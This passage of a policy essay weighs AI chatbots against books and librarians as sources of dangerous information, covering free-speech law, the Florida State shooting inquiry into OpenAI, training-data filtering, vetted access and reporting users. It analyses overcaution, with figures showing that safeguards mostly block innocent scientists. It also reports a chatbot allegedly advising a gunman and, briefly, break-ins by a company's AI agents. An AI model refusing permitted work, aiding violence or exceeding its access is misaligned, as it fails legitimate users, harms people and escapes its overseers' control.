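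Banning books for the instructions they contain would be nearly as hard. A government can punish people for publishing true information they obtained lawfully only if it has an interest "of the highest order" and the restriction is narrowly tailored to serve it. Preventing bombings is such an interest. But Congress would presumably leave the same facts in encyclopaedias and government manuals, so a ban on other books would achieve too little to count as narrowly tailored. That the information is "already public" is therefore a strong legal argument against a ban, even though it is weak evidence about risk.

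That argument has much less force when someone helps with a particular crime. The department gives the example of a bank's blueprint, which a professor may show to architecture students. But someone who gives it to robbers to help them is their accomplice if the robbery takes place, even if the blueprint came from a textbook.

*Rice v. Paladin* (1997) involved a harder case, a publisher who helps criminals in general without knowing any of them. Paladin Enterprises sold *Hit Man*, a guide to contract killing. James Perry bought it and followed several of its instructions when he murdered three people in Maryland. The victims' families sued the publisher, but a trial court ruled that the First Amendment protected the book. The Department of Justice thought the court was wrong to protect such a publisher regardless of its intent, and a federal appeals court soon ruled that the First Amendment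 did not protect the book.

The ruling is narrow because Paladin had agreed, for the purposes of the argument, that it intended criminals to use the book to plan murders. Few publishers would concede that, and Paladin itself said its intended readers included novelists and police officers. A company that trains its model to refuse criminals is in a very different position on intent. It may have more trouble with the knowledge test, because users sometimes tell a chatbot what they are planning.

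### Publishing or personal assistance

A model's answer resembles both a published text and a human adviser's help. A company offers one model to millions of people, as a publisher offers a book, and usually no employee reads a conversation before the model replies. But the reply depends on what the user has typed, as an adviser's would.

Florida is investigating whether such a reply can make a company criminally responsible. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Police say that the accused, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT about weapons, ammunition and where on campus he would find the most people, and that it gave him advice. Broadband Breakfast's *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year* (2026) reports that on 21 April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI for possible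 aiding and abetting. His office demanded the company's policies and training materials on threats of harm. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", he said. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT was not responsible and that the company had identified an account it believed was Ikner's and given the information to the police.

ChatGPT is not a person, however, and OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that the gunman's questions included when the campus was busiest and how Florida punishes school shooters. A student or a crime writer might ask either question, though together they look like a plan, especially in hindsight. Even if the model's answers amounted to help,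 a prosecutor would probably have to show that someone at OpenAI had the necessary knowledge or intent.

Section 842(p) would not obviously apply, because it covers explosives and similar weapons but generally not ordinary guns. The case is also weak evidence of uplift, since a student can observe when a campus is busy. But under the Department of Justice's reasoning about the bank blueprint, an accomplice isn't excused just because the information is public.

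The civil lawsuits raise the same question. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product, let alone a defective one. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports a victim's widow's argument that the First Amendment can't protect the company. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss the claims.

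Uthmeier has also proposed a law that would make companies liable whenever AI that they own, control or distribute takes part in a crime, according to CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Taken literally, the proposal would drop the tests of intent and knowledge that protect encyclopaedias. But nobody had drafted the bill when he announced it in September, and he also asked how much executives knew, so a final version might keep some form of those tests.

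A knowledge test has a drawback too, because it could reward companies for not reviewing users' accounts. OpenAI also faces 41 lawsuits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that, according to the plaintiffs, two employees who reviewed the attacker's account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the police. OpenAI says it concluded that the case fell below its threshold for notifying them. A company that never reviewed accounts would not face this particular accusation, but deliberate ignorance may not be a safe defence. The Department of Justice said of a related law that people who teach the use of explosives can't escape guilt by deliberately ignoring the facts about a student's plans.

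For the purpose of restrictions, a chatbot is more like a librarian than a book. A librarian can turn away someone who announces a plan to hurt people and still help everyone else. The Department of Justice preferred a rule of this kind because it doesn't restrict general publication. Even a strong defender of open libraries could accept such a rule for a model, at least when the user's intention is clear. It is harder to apply when the company has to guess what the user intends.

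The First Amendment restricts governments, so it doesn't prevent a company from making its own model refuse. A law requiring refusals would be open to challenge, particularly if it covered public facts and applied to every user. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with its chatbot. If courts agree, they may treat some restrictions on models much like restrictions on books.

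### What a company can still control

The practical difference between a model and a book depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its company's computers, so every request passes through them, while an open-weight model can run on the user's own computer.

| Control | Printed book | Hosted model | Downloaded open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave material out beforehand | Yes | Yes | Yes, before release |
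| Refuse a particular person | A library or shop can, for its own copies | Yes | Only while the safeguards remain |
| Give some people more access | A library can keep a book behind the desk | Yes | No |
| Report a suspicious user | A librarian or bookseller might | Yes | No |
| Change or withdraw it later | Only in new copies | Yes | Only in new versions |

A downloaded model is as hard to recall as a book, although it can still combine sources and tailor its answers to the user. The best chance to restrict it is before release, for instance by choosing what it learns.

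In 2023, Soice and colleagues proposed that experts identify the publications most relevant to causing mass death, and that developers leave those and related web pages out of the training data. They argued that a model can't reveal or reason with information it lacks, and that the omission would hamper only future research in the affected fields. That research may include work on vaccines and treatments. The list of publications would also need protection, since an attacker could use it to choose what to read.

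O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material afterwards, for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. This resistance is an advantage over training a model to refuse, which people can often undo easily.

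But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when a person or a search tool supplied it in the prompt. Filtering therefore leaves the user to find the sources, which is part of the work a model would otherwise save. It gives less protection against someone who already has the right papers and wants help understanding them. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, and an experiment with small models can't rule that out.

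Companies can also vary access by user. Under vetted access, a researcher proves who they are and where they work, and the company relaxes some safeguards for them. The government did something similar with its scenarios for chemical plant leaks, which people could read in supervised rooms but not online. A hosted model makes this much easier because the company can change one person's access without needing a reading room.

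Vetting works best against outsiders. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters of 2001, the sender was an army scientist who would probably have passed any check. The people in Anthropic's five biological cases also seem to have been working scientists. Whoever runs a vetting scheme could still withdraw a user's access later, but would have to keep monitoring users after approving them.

### Legitimate science that safeguards block

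Because malicious users are rare, even an accurate safeguard will mostly block innocent people. Suppose a million people ask a model about pathogens in a year and 100 of them mean harm (both figures are invented). A safeguard that stops 95% of the malicious users and 1% of the others will block 95 malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it blocks will be malicious.

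A restriction that wrongly blocks some users might still be worthwhile if they lose ten minutes and attackers lose their only source of help. It would not be worthwhile if attackers can switch to an open-weight model while a laboratory loses weeks of work. Vetted access could restore service to most of the blocked professionals, but students, independent researchers and scientists at little-known institutions would find it hardest to qualify.

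A refusal rate averaged over all users can hide this burden. If safeguards block 0.2% of all conversations, and all of those blocked are among the 1% that concern biology, the model refuses one biology conversation in five. The useful figure is the refusal rate for ordinary questions from working biologists, broken down by field, since a virologist may get far more refusals than a plant scientist.

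Safeguards rarely hindered the novices in the 2026 comparison, but they may hinder a virologist more today, because the novices used models from mid-2025 and Anthropic has since put stricter safeguards on its strongest models. Limiting the bird-flu researcher to weaker models was a sensible precaution if the work was dangerous, but otherwise it was a loss to disease surveillance.

### Who reads the questions

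A company can report dangerous users only if software or staff examine what people ask. Uthmeier thinks the police should have been told about Ikner's questions so that they could assess the threat themselves. It is hard to disagree after a shooting, but in the invented example, a company that reported everyone it flagged would give the police the names of about 10,000 innocent people along with those of the 95 dangerous ones.

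The Tumbler Ridge case shows how hard it can be to choose a threshold. According to Infobae, OpenAI told the court that none of the attacker's more than 10,000 messages had mentioned the school. This supports the company's claim that it couldn't have foreseen the target, but it doesn't address the plaintiffs' argument that the conversations about gun violence were alarming enough, whatever the target.

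In 1918 American librarians readily agreed to give military intelligence the names of people who asked about explosives. Today their profession treats what someone reads as confidential. After the Patriot Act of 2001 made it easier for the FBI to demand library records in secret, some libraries began destroying their records sooner. Librarians worry that people will avoid subjects they have every right to learn about if they expect the authorities to see what they read.

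The same worry is stronger for chatbots, because a borrowing record shows only that someone took out a book, while a conversation may contain their reasons, fears and half-formed ideas. Someone with violent thoughts might stop describing them to a chatbot that reports to the police, and might then talk to nobody or to a model on their own computer. But a chatbot company can sometimes see a person's plans develop over months, which librarians rarely can. Limiting reports to credible and specific threats, with a person reviewing each case, would protect most users' privacy but miss some attackers.

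### A few companies as gatekeepers

A reader turned away by one library can try another. Users of the most capable models have far fewer companies to choose from, and those companies decide which questions are too dangerous, who counts as a researcher and which countries may use the service. The First Amendment limits what an American public library may do to readers because the library is part of government, but it doesn't limit how a private company treats its users.

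Outsiders can't easily check how companies use this power, since the companies hold most of the evidence. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI asked the court to keep the attacker's full account history sealed, saying its release could harm the Canadian police investigation. The provincial government and the school district replied that sealing it would hide more than 4,000 pages, and proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts. The publisher of the *Wall Street Journal* has asked the judge to open the records.

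Moving the decisions to government wouldn't remove the problem, as the library orders of 1918 and 1942 show. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Uthmeier asked a Florida court to stop OpenAI from developing its models without independent safety mechanisms. That request went well beyond blocking dangerous answers. He may have had good reasons, including recent break-ins by the company's AI agents, but few libraries have faced a comparable demand.

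Open-weight models limit the power of any one gatekeeper, because a scientist whom a company turns away can download one and ask it instead, but an attacker can do the same. A less drastic check would be to require companies to publish their refusal rates by field, explain why they deny someone access, and let an independent body hear appeals. Scientists could then challenge a mistaken refusal, and the company would not have to remove the safeguard for everyone.
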